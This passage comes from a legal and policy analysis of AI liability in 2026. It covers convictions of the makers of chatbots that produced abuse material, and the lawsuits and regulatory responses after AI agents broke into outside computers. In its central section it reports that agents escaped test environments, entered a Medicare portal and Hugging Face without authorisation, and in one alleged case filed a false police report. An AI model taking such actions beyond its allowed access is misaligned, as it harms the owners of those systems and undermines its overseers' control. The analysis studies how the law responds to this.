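The Chinese makers were easier to convict than OpenAI or xAI would be because the crime concerns the material itself. Prosecutors did not have to show that anyone wanted a particular person hurt. They could prove the profit motive from the fees, and the purpose from the prompts and disabled safeguards. Both teams were also small enough that the same people altered the model and collected the money, so no court had to decide whose state of mind counted as the company's. The companies that trained the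 underlying models were less directly involved, and no charges against them are known.

American courts can also convict the maker of a tool with an obviously criminal purpose. A Ukrainian developer ran OnlyFake, a website that used AI to forge identity documents. A federal judge in Manhattan sentenced him to the year he had already spent in jail, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*. In Britain, a bill that the government introduced in February 2025 also targeted toolmakers. It created an offence of making, possessing or distributing an AI tool designed to generate child abuse images, with up to five years in prison. The offence does not cover general-purpose models unless somebody has adapted them for that purpose.

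### Would Alien Chat's makers be convicted elsewhere?

Alien Chat's makers would probably have escaped conviction in the United States if their users were adults, but not for lack of intent. Since 1959 the Supreme Court has required proof that a seller of obscene material knew what it contained, and the system prompt would be strong evidence that the makers knew.

The obstacle would be the definition of obscenity. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), material is obscene only if it appeals to a prurient interest by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Text can meet that test. In 2021 a Texas jury convicted a man whose website published written stories of child sexual abuse. But American prosecutors rarely charge anyone over written fiction about adults. English prosecutors have a similar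 policy on pornography meant for adults that shows lawful acts between consenting adults.

In August 2026 a federal appeals panel held that the First Amendment protects a person who keeps AI-made child abuse images at home if they show no real child, Cole reports. The defendant still faces charges of producing and distributing such material, and an app maker that sells pictures to customers could not rely on that right. German law may go further. According to a study described in the University of Passau's *Who bears responsibility for AI-generated child pornography?*, technology companies can be prosecuted there if they tolerate such abuse. Prosecutors would still need evidence that someone knew about it, as in the Paris investigation of X.

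### Months from arrest to final outcome

These crimes went on for months, so the table counts from the arrest, which is also the first binding step.

| Defendants | Arrest | Final outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien Chat's two makers, Shanghai | April 2024 | Four years and 18 months, upheld 3 December 2026 | About 32 months |
| Six makers, Yuyao | By September 2025 | Just over three to just under four years, final by October 2026 | About 13 months |
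| Nelson, user, Bolton | June 2023 | 18 years, October 2024 | About 16 months |
| Strahler, user, Ohio | June 2025 | 15 years, 8 September 2026 | About 15 months |

Both users pleaded guilty, so neither went to trial, and the six makers in Yuyao did not appeal. The Alien Chat defendants contested everything, and their case lasted longer than the shorter of the two sentences.

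## AI agents that broke into outside systems, 2026: harm without a human intruder

A Shanghai court convicted the makers of Alien Chat largely on an instruction they had written for their model. In 2026, by contrast, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google (systems that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision) entered outsiders' computers, and no person appears to have chosen those targets. In June, for example, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal while working on a request to research medical spending. By early December, at least five civil or regulatory cases concerned the break-ins or cited them, but none had produced a decision on who was responsible.

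### From break-in to disclosure

The Australian case has the best-documented dates, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from them. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

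| Date in 2026 | Days since the breach | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | 84 | Agency staff find the email in an inbox for tips from the public |
| 15 September | 88 | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal |
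| 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 23 September | 96 | The breach becomes public |

OpenAI has a partial excuse for the first 54 days, since it found the breach only by going back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because the company already had a record of the breach and needed only to send an email. When it did email the agency, it said it had found no evidence that patients' records or personal information had been accessed. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the hack in a speech to the United Nations and told Sam Altman he was disappointed (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). He also said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

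OpenAI was quicker to disclose the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and did so the same month. Hundreds of agents escaped a test environment and broke in, and OpenAI took days to notice, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed four break-ins between 30 July and 9 September, all during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company explained that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

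The known cases are probably a small sample. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour. Most of those examined so far had caused no known harm, and some were not break-ins. The nonprofit groups behind the complaint allege that in one incident, an agent submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police.

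### Nobody had to tell the victim

The owner of a computer cannot sue over a break-in by an AI agent if only the company that made the agent knows about it. Cruise, the robotaxi company, had to report crashes to its regulator within a day, and prosecutors later charged it over an incomplete report. AI companies had no equally clear duty to report break-ins by their agents.

A 2025 California law gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but loss of control over a model qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, counted from when they learn of the model's part in it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, but the reports go to the European Commission, not to the victim. Neither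 rule fits well when an agent copies some statistics from an Australian portal.

### Why computer crime law fits badly

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information from it. Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in 1986 to exclude mistaken and careless access.

The law doesn't require a person to have picked each target. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet and crashed many of them. He had not meant to cause the damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use.

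Nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended a break-in in the Medicare case, where the task was ordinary research. The Anthropic tests were closer to Morris's case because the testers did want the models to break into something. But the testers believed the target was a simulation, and attacking your own simulation is lawful. A prosecutor would have to prove that the testers intended to enter a real computer without permission, and the configuration mistake is evidence that they did not.

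The basic hacking offences under English and Australian law require the accused to know that the access is unauthorised, so the case would not be much easier in either country.

### Recklessness, corporate knowledge and repetition

American hacking law punishes recklessness only when it causes damage after an intentional break-in. A company that tests dangerous models on a poorly isolated network and carelessly lets an agent out has not intentionally broken in, so it has not committed this offence. A legislature would have to create a crime of recklessly running a system that enters other people's computers to cover such a company.

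Prosecutors could also look for knowledge inside the company, but they would need to find a person who knew what the software was doing. US federal law makes a company liable for crimes its employees commit at work. An AI agent is not an employee, and it isn't an agent in the legal sense either, because the law recognises only people and organisations as agents.

Prosecutors have an easier task under Australia's federal criminal code, because they can attribute intention to a company whose corporate culture tolerated lawbreaking. But the code still normally requires an employee, officer or legal agent to have committed the act, which would be a serious obstacle in the Medicare case.

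The companies' legal position weakens as their agents complete more runs. If one run in 100 million ended in a break-in, two billion runs would produce about 20, and a company that knew the rate could be practically certain that some would happen. American criminal law often treats practical certainty as knowledge. That would help prosecutors under a law that requires only knowledge, but less under the federal hacking law, because a company can expect accidental break-ins without intending them.

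Earlier incidents are better evidence of recklessness, but their value depends on their dates. A breach that OpenAI recorded on 12 August cannot show what its staff knew in June. But if a similar agent escapes from a similar test in 2027, the company won't be able to say that nobody could have expected it.

No criminal charge over the break-ins had become public by early December 2026. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, was already conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the university shooting, but he used the break-ins as evidence in his civil case. California also filed a civil suit.

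### A civil suit under a hacking statute

On 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. LASST argues that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It relies on California's computer crime law, which is easier to apply to an AI agent than the federal one. The California law covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. LASST therefore needs to prove knowledge, not intention, and only on the balance of probabilities.

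Since 1 January 2026, a California statute has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a suit by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", so OpenAI cannot simply answer that the agents acted by themselves. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST uses this rule to pre-empt that defence, and that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

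The statute removes an excuse, but OpenAI can still argue that none of its staff knew the agents were entering Hugging Face's systems. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards. That would be good evidence of carelessness but weaker evidence that anyone knew about this intrusion while it was happening, especially since lawyers from LASST also worked on the November complaint, which alleges that OpenAI found out days later.

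### Who can sue over a small or shared loss

LASST has another difficulty, because the agents did not break into its computers. California's computer crime law lets the owner or lessee of the computer or data sue if they suffer a loss. Hugging Face could presumably meet that test, but no suit by the company had become public by early December.

A victim with a small loss has little reason to sue, and the federal hacking law usually requires a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. If agents broke into 1,000 small organisations and each spent $2,000 checking its systems, the total loss would be $2 million, but no single organisation would reach the $5,000 minimum. The Justice Department can add up losses from related break-ins when it prosecutes, but private claimants generally can't.

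When the main harm is danger to the public, the obvious law to sue under in California is the Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that are unfair or break another law. Since voters tightened it in 2004, private claimants can sue only if they lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement if it diverted staff time and resources to respond to the practice, for reasons other than preparing the lawsuit. Advocacy groups can sue on this basis, but must show what they spent and why. Offlimits, the Dutch charity that sued over Grok's images, did not have to meet such a requirement, because Dutch law let it represent the people affected.

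An attorney general doesn't have to show any loss, so California's suit over the Hugging Face attack should avoid the fight over standing that the nonprofits face. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out" the company (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). That objection has some basis, since models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also carried out break-ins, but a defendant rarely wins by showing that others did the same thing.

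### The suit to freeze frontier AI

Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco on 12 November. They want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models, and their only claim is under the Unfair Competition Law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits call five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves with little human help, and the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks) or anything more capable.

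The groups use the break-ins mainly as evidence that the companies cannot control their models. The rest of the argument comes from the companies' own warnings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. In a November filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That possibility is the strongest reason for asking a court to act beforehand, because compensation is no use if the loss is larger than any defendant or insurer could pay.

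The suit's weakness is that no statute forbids building a more capable AI model. The groups can rely on the law's ban on "unfair" practices, but a judge would have to decide how much risk society should accept from a whole industry. California courts can decline such cases when the remedy would require them to take over a regulator's job or settle complex economic policy. The narrower LASST suit avoids this problem because hacking is already illegal. Neither the court nor any defendant had responded to the four groups' complaint by 13 November, and no ruling had become public by early December.

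### Florida's request for an injunction

On 28 September, six weeks before the nonprofits asked for a halt, Uthmeier asked a Florida state court for a temporary injunction. It would stop OpenAI and Altman from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. A federal judge had just sent the state's June lawsuit back to that court, where Uthmeier had filed it, according to Dickerson (2026), *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*.

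Uthmeier cited the Hugging Face attack, the Medicare breach, attempts to hack US government websites, and two-day-old news that investigators were looking at tens of thousands of incidents. OpenAI's spokesman said that safe development starts with what companies do themselves and that the company would work with states on rules for the whole industry, Walker and Lotz reported. No ruling had become public by early December, more than two months later.

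Florida's request to ban OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors fits a consumer protection case, because the state accuses the company of misleading parents. Its request to halt new models fits poorly, because Florida consumers don't use the models OpenAI is still training, and the best-known victims of the break-ins are outside the state. To grant the halt, the judge would have to accept that a claim about advertising and product safety justifies controlling research in California. A judge who doubted this could still grant the ban for minors.

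### Australia's response

Australia had better grounds to act than Florida, since an agent had entered one of its government's systems, but its legal case was weak. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had taken personal data, so privacy law, which European regulators used against Clearview and X, was of little use. Criminal law required a guilty mind, and nobody had found one. A claim for damages would have required a loss, and the main loss was the time officials spent checking and repairing the portal.

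The government therefore used its political powers. According to Information Age, it set up a taskforce and ordered its agencies to conduct a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for a dedicated AI safety law in 2027. Such a law could require companies to tell victims promptly, but it would reach a foreign developer's internal tests only if the company had business in Australia that it wanted to keep.

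### The AI Act and the exemption for research

Of the regulators in these cases, only the European Commission's AI Office has specific powers over the developers of large AI models. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were not enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, announced the requests at a summit in Dublin. They cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

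Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wants to know whether the agents affected any organisation based in the EU.

*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company for giving incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request for information. That would be far easier to prove than a failure to manage risk, and the criminal charge against Cruise concerned a similar fault.

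The companies' best defence is that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Both companies' break-ins happened during tests, and the exemption is meant to let developers experiment without first meeting every rule for finished products. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covers the incidents.

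The Commission has two possible answers. The stronger is that providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks that arise from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this reading, the offence is the company's poor assessment, and the break-in is evidence of it. The Commission could also argue that the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, since the agents reached real companies. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, so a test that reached them by accident may not qualify.

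That argument works best if the model that escaped was a version of one the company already sells in Europe. If the model was never released, the Commission would have to explain how a duty on providers can apply before the model is provided to anyone. The timing is also a complication, because the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, though the underlying duties had applied since August 2025.

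### The companies' own pauses

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, eight days before Florida asked a court to make it stop. It had found that a research model had gained limited internet access. The company had said it would resume only with more safeguards and "alignment improvements", and it restarted on 1 October, as it described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and said that no incident had prompted the delay.

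A pause of this kind needs no proof or legal power, and it can start within hours of a discovery. It can also cover the training of unreleased models, where courts and regulators are least sure of their authority. But OpenAI decided for itself when it had met its own conditions, and nobody outside the company could have enforced them. A court order would last until a judge lifted it. Neither pause bound any competitor, whereas the nonprofits' suit names five of the largest developers.

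### Days from the Medicare breach

The days run from 19 June 2026, including for the cases that mainly concern Hugging Face.

| Route | First binding step | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal prosecution | None known | None |
| Statutory civil suit, Florida | None known; injunction requested on day 101 | Open |
| Statutory civil suit, LASST | None known | Open; filed on day 102 |
| Statutory civil suit, four nonprofits | None known | Open; filed on day 146 |
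| State civil suit, California | None known | Open; reported on day 150 |
| Regulator action, European Commission | Requests for information, by day 117 | Open; no formal investigation yet |
| OpenAI's own pause | None; voluntary from day 93 | Training resumed on day 104 |

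## Whether the prospect of sanctions changes conduct: developers and users

OpenAI stopped training its strongest models in September 2026, before any court or regulator had ruled on the break-ins. It may have acted out of caution, embarrassment or fear of lawsuits, but outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Economists have a standard way to estimate how much a possible sanction should matter to a company, and researchers in older fields, such as medicine and workplace safety, have measured how people actually respond.

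### The expected sanction

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker argued that people consider both the likelihood and the size of a penalty. A company's expected sanction for an accident is the chance of the accident, times the chance that a court then holds the company liable, times the sum it would pay. A payment due in several years counts for less, because the company can invest the money in the meantime. A company that cares only about money will take a precaution if it costs less than the resulting reduction in the expected sanction.

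Suppose a developer is about to release an AI assistant that tells patients at home when to take their medicines. There is a 10% chance that its errors will cause $100 million of harm, and more testing would remove that risk at a cost of $6 million. The expected harm is $10 million, so the testing is worthwhile for society. It is also worthwhile for the developer if the developer would certainly have to pay for all the harm immediately.

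Now suppose the victims have only one chance in four of winning, because some never learn that the software was at fault and others cannot prove it. The expected sanction falls to $2.5 million, and the developer saves money by skipping the tests. A court can offset the low chance by multiplying the award by four, which brings the expected sanction back to $10 million. Economists often defend punitive damages on this ground. The multiplier should be close to one when victims nearly always win and rise as their chance of winning falls.

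Delay undoes part of the correction. The Florida jury reached its verdict against Tesla more than six years after the crash. If the developer can earn 10% a year on its money, $400 million due in six years costs it about as much as $226 million today. The expected sanction then drops to $5.6 million, slightly less than the price of the tests. Courts can add interest to make up for the delay. A Texas court added $67 million to a $105 million patent award against Twitter, according to the *S-1/A* that SpaceX, which now owns Twitter, filed for its 2026 share sale.

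Courts cannot increase deterrence by awarding more than a developer and its insurers can pay. If they can pay only $200 million, an award of $400 million costs them $200 million.

| Circumstances | Sum the developer pays | Expected sanction in today's money |
|---|---|---|
| Certain liability, immediate payment | $100 million | $10 million |
| One chance in four of liability | $100 million | $2.5 million |
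| Award multiplied by four | $400 million | $10 million |
| Multiplied award, due in six years | $400 million | $5.6 million |
| The same, but the developer can pay only $200 million | $200 million | $2.8 million |

The model leaves out several complications. The managers who skip the tests may have left the company by the time of the award, and nobody knows the 10% figure in advance. Bad publicity can also drive away customers long before any judgment.

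### Shavell's four factors

If the threat of a lawsuit is too weak, a government can set safety rules instead. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified four things that should decide between the two approaches: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a suit, and what each system costs to run.

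Liability works well when the people who create a risk understand it better than officials do, because they can choose the cheapest precaution themselves. AI developers usually have this advantage, since they hold the test results and the logs. The advantage shrinks for the rarest and worst failures, which no company has yet seen. A regulator that collects incident reports from every developer may also notice a pattern that a single company would miss. Users know their own purposes far better than any official could.

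Developers and users vary widely in their ability to pay. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September, enough to pay for any ordinary accident. Smaller developers can run out of money, as Character.AI did, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. Most individual users could not pay even a modest award. Shavell argued in a 1985 article on criminal law that prison is most useful against people who cannot pay, because the threat of losing money does not deter them.

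Developers often avoid lawsuits when the harm is hidden, as with hiring software and undisclosed break-ins, or spread thinly across many people. Users escape by giving false names or living abroad.

Relying on courts costs little until somebody sues, whereas inspectors have to visit careful companies as well as careless ones. No agency could supervise hundreds of millions of chatbot users, so the law has to deal with them mostly after harm has occurred. Few companies train the most powerful models, so inspecting them is comparatively cheap.

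The case for regulating those companies is therefore strong on every factor except knowledge, but lawsuits may still be useful against them. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concluded that combining regulation and liability generally works better than using either alone, because regulators lack information and liability deters less when injurers escape suit or cannot pay. A rule can set a minimum, and the threat of a suit gives a company a reason to do more than the rule requires.

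### Charging for the catastrophe in advance

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, accepts that no company could pay for a catastrophe but still wants to rely mainly on tort law to reduce the risk of one. Weil's paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* starts from the claim that most of the expected harm from AI would come from disasters too large to compensate. In the magazine Noema, Weil gives the example of a system that kills a million people. The first awards would bankrupt the company, so it would have no financial reason to make the disaster any smaller.

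Weil proposes making the company pay for the large risk when its system causes a smaller accident. Suppose, using invented figures, that releasing a model creates a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster and a 5% chance of an accident that does $50 million of harm. The disaster risk costs society $100 million on average. If a court added $2 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened, the developer would also face an average charge of $100 million for the disaster risk (5% of $2 billion), and any step that reduced both risks would save it money.

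American law doesn't currently allow this. Weil's summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, names two obstacles: claimants must prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages only within narrow limits. Weil would remove the first by applying strict liability, which already covers people who keep wild animals or blast with dynamite. By February 2026, the proposal also included compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026), which hosted a talk by Weil.

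Punitive damages are harder to change, because some of the limits come from the Constitution. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be lawful. The hypothetical award is 40 times the compensation. At nine times, it would be $450 million, and the expected charge for the disaster would fall from $100 million to $22.5 million. In 2007 the Court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case, and a disaster that hasn't happened has harmed nobody. A legislature could try to avoid both rulings by setting a charge for the risk in a statute, but the result would look more like a tax than a tort award.

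Weil's plan also depends on the smaller accident happening. Commenters on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* objected that companies might learn to prevent the minor accidents that serve as warnings without reducing the catastrophic risk. Weil accepted that this was a real danger. His remedy is to raise punitive damages for accidents closely linked to the catastrophic risk, so that a developer gains most from precautions that reduce both. This is sensible in principle, but a jury would have to estimate a link that AI researchers dispute.

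### Tort law until the rules arrive

Existing law exposes developers to large claims. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 RAND report by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, explains that developers owe a duty of reasonable care even if no legislature passes an AI liability law. A developer that neglects the industry's leading safety practices, such as rigorous testing for misuse, is more likely to lose a lawsuit. The report finds liability much less certain when someone else misuses the model, and states may decide such cases differently. That uncertainty weakens the incentive to take precautions, because a developer can't easily tell which ones would protect it.

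Ramakrishnan also argued, in a Lawfare article with Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung, that regulation should be the main tool, with tort law as a useful gap-filler until proper rules exist. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability deals directly with the underlying problem that developers impose risks on people who have no say and get no compensation. A regulator has to know which precautions work, whereas a court that makes developers pay for harm can leave them to find out. This is Weil's best argument, because safety methods are changing quickly and a written rule can soon be out of date. The argument is weakest on Shavell's second factor, because a developer that cannot pay for a disaster will search for precautions only up to the value of what it can lose.

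A formal model by Chen et al. supports parts of both positions. They find that making developers pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can benefit society, even when it discourages some research. But when the research specifically aims to reduce extreme risks, liability cannot produce the best result, and rules that limit those risks can do better.

Other recent proposals would make lawsuits easier to win without imposing strict liability. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes keeping negligence but adding a "malfunction doctrine" like the one in product liability law, which lets a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed. If a model did something that would be serious wrongdoing in a person, the victim would not have to identify the careless engineer. Such a rule might have helped the owner of a computer that an AI agent broke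 into. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difficulty of establishing liability partly to laboratories' secrecy and proposes that developers document their safety work, drawing on practice in nuclear energy and aviation software.

### Would more liability stifle development?

Some critics think that developers already face too much liability. Policy analyst Dean Ball notes in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that tort law applies in the background unless a statute removes it. In a separate 2025 paper, he proposed protecting developers that met a private certifying body's standards from some claims over their customers' misuse. Two US Senate bills from 2025 differ sharply. The RISE Act would shield developers that publish certain information from some claims over errors in tools for professionals such as doctors, while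 the AI LEAD Act would let people sue over AI systems as defective products.

Evidence from other industries suggests that the effect of liability on innovation depends on how heavy the liability is and where it falls. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) found that American manufacturers with low or moderate liability costs did more product research as those costs rose. Liability discouraged research only when its costs were very high.

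Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022) studied a case in which liability fell on the wrong company. After Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt, injured patients sued the chemical company DuPont, which had supplied a raw material. Suppliers became reluctant to sell to implant makers, and inventors filed far fewer implant patents. AI has a similar supply chain. If a small app company cannot pay, victims will sue the model's supplier, which may then stop serving small customers. The implant case is a fair argument against broad liability for suppliers, but not against liability for the company that made the dangerous design decision.

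### Insurers step back

Insurance can weaken deterrence, because a company whose insurer pays every claim has less reason to be careful unless the insurer charges more for riskier conduct or requires precautions. An insurer needs data to do either, and EconoFact reports that insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents. Many are leaving the risk with their customers instead.

In January 2026 Verisk, whose subsidiary ISO writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Insurance Journal (2026), one removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising harms from a business's general liability policy. Another removes cover only for advertising harms, and the third applies to claims over products and completed work. The insurer Berkley introduced a broader exclusion, which it calls absolute, for policies that protect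 directors and professionals. It applies to nearly any use or development of AI.

Much will depend on how insurers define generative AI. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big "I", a trade association of insurance agents, quotes a definition that covers any trained system able to create "content or responses". A chatbot clearly qualifies, but software that steers a delivery robot might not, and a court would have to decide whether a score for a job applicant is a "response".

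As of July 2026, nobody knew how many insurers would adopt the exclusions. Some may charge higher premiums instead, since a policy that excludes AI is hard to sell to a business that uses it everywhere. In *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, Rosanes (2026) reported in September that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, which leaves room for disputes after a claim. In *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, Lucas (2026) found in November that exclusions were spreading and that most customers had not checked their cover. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) fears that businesses without cover will avoid AI, and proposes four government measures to build a market for AI insurance.

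Losing insurance cover gives a company with money a stronger incentive to be careful, because it will pay any award itself, but if the company has no money, the loss of cover mainly hurts the victims. A business that cannot insure its use of a chatbot may ask the developer to promise to pay for its losses. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic has made some promises of this kind with no upper limit. Such promises move the cost to the company best able to change the model.

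Developers have trouble buying enough cover for themselves. In October 2025 Insurance Journal, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. Cover of $300 million might pay for one verdict like the one against Tesla. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering setting aside investors' money for settlements. Sellers found that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

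Weil's plan would need far more cover than this, since the hypothetical $2 billion award is almost seven times the highest cover reported for OpenAI. California and New York also forbid insurers to pay punitive damages, because the wrongdoer would otherwise avoid the punishment. A law requiring developers to insure against Weil's awards would have to override that rule.

### The sums companies set aside

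A company's accounts are another measure of how seriously it takes its legal risk. American accounting rules require a company to record a loss that is probable and that it can reasonably estimate. SpaceX recorded $530 million for probable litigation losses at the end of 2025. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) wrongly presented the sum, about €460 million, as the cost of the legal risks linked to Grok.

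The $530 million covers every probable loss in the group. SpaceX's filing describes the $172 million patent judgment and the EU's €120 million fine against X, which could together account for more than half of it. The filing also lists the American suits over Grok's images, but the earliest dates from January 2026, after the balance-sheet date. SpaceX says it cannot yet estimate a loss for matters outside the $530 million, so the part set aside for Grok may well be zero. By August the total had fallen to $354 million, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). A sum that mainly concerned Grok would be unlikely to shrink by a third while new Grok suits were arriving.

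Even the larger figure, $530 million, is small for SpaceX. Its AI business spent $12.7 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025, or about $530 million every 15 days. Losing access to some markets is a more serious threat. The Jerusalem Post reported that SpaceX's draft prospectus listed this as a risk, and that it had already happened. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast. Still, it fits the Cruise case, in which a suspension cost the company far more than its fines did.

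### What happens to behaviour

No study has yet measured whether the threat of sanctions makes AI companies safer. Several companies changed their products after a suit or an order, but public pressure was usually rising at the same time. The best evidence on whether sanctions change conduct comes from fields with thousands of comparable cases.

Hospitals are the most studied example in tort law. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black (2022) found that after five American states limited damages for medical malpractice in the early 2000s, preventable complications in their hospitals rose compared with those in other states. This suggests that the fear of lawsuits had made doctors more careful. But Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan (1996) found that spending on elderly heart patients was 5% to 9% lower in states that reduced doctors' liability, and the patients fared no worse, so some of the care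 that lawsuits had encouraged was wasted. An AI developer afraid of lawsuits might likewise add warnings and refusals that protect it from liability more than they help users.

The evidence on data protection fines is mixed. Adrian Ford and colleagues found that the share prices of companies fined under the GDPR fell by about 1% within three days, a loss that usually far exceeded the fine. But a falling share price does not show that a company treats data better. Filippo Lancieri (2022) reviewed 26 studies of European and Californian privacy law and found a wide gap between the rules and what companies did. Fines seem to work better when the regulator also issues a specific order and the company wants to stay in the market. In January 2022 France's regulator fined Google €150 million for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept, and threatened another €100,000 for each day of delay.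 Google added a "reject all" button across Europe that spring. Clearview, which had nothing to lose in Europe, ignored a similar order.

The evidence is most convincing for regular inspection, because California chose some workplaces for safety inspections at random. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared them with similar workplaces that were not inspected and found 9.4% fewer injuries at the inspected ones, with no sign of lost jobs. Johnson (2020) later found that one press release about a company's safety violations improved compliance at nearby workplaces as much as 210 inspections would have. Most of the fines behind those press releases were modest, so much of the improvement seems to have come from the publicity.

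Criminal penalties for companies are harder to study because prosecutions are rare. Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues (2016) combined the results of dozens of studies of corporate crime. Single measures, such as a new law or a punishment, had small or inconsistent effects, while combinations of inspections, penalties and cooperation with companies worked better. Shavell's model had predicted that using several tools together would help.

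### Why certainty matters more than severity for users

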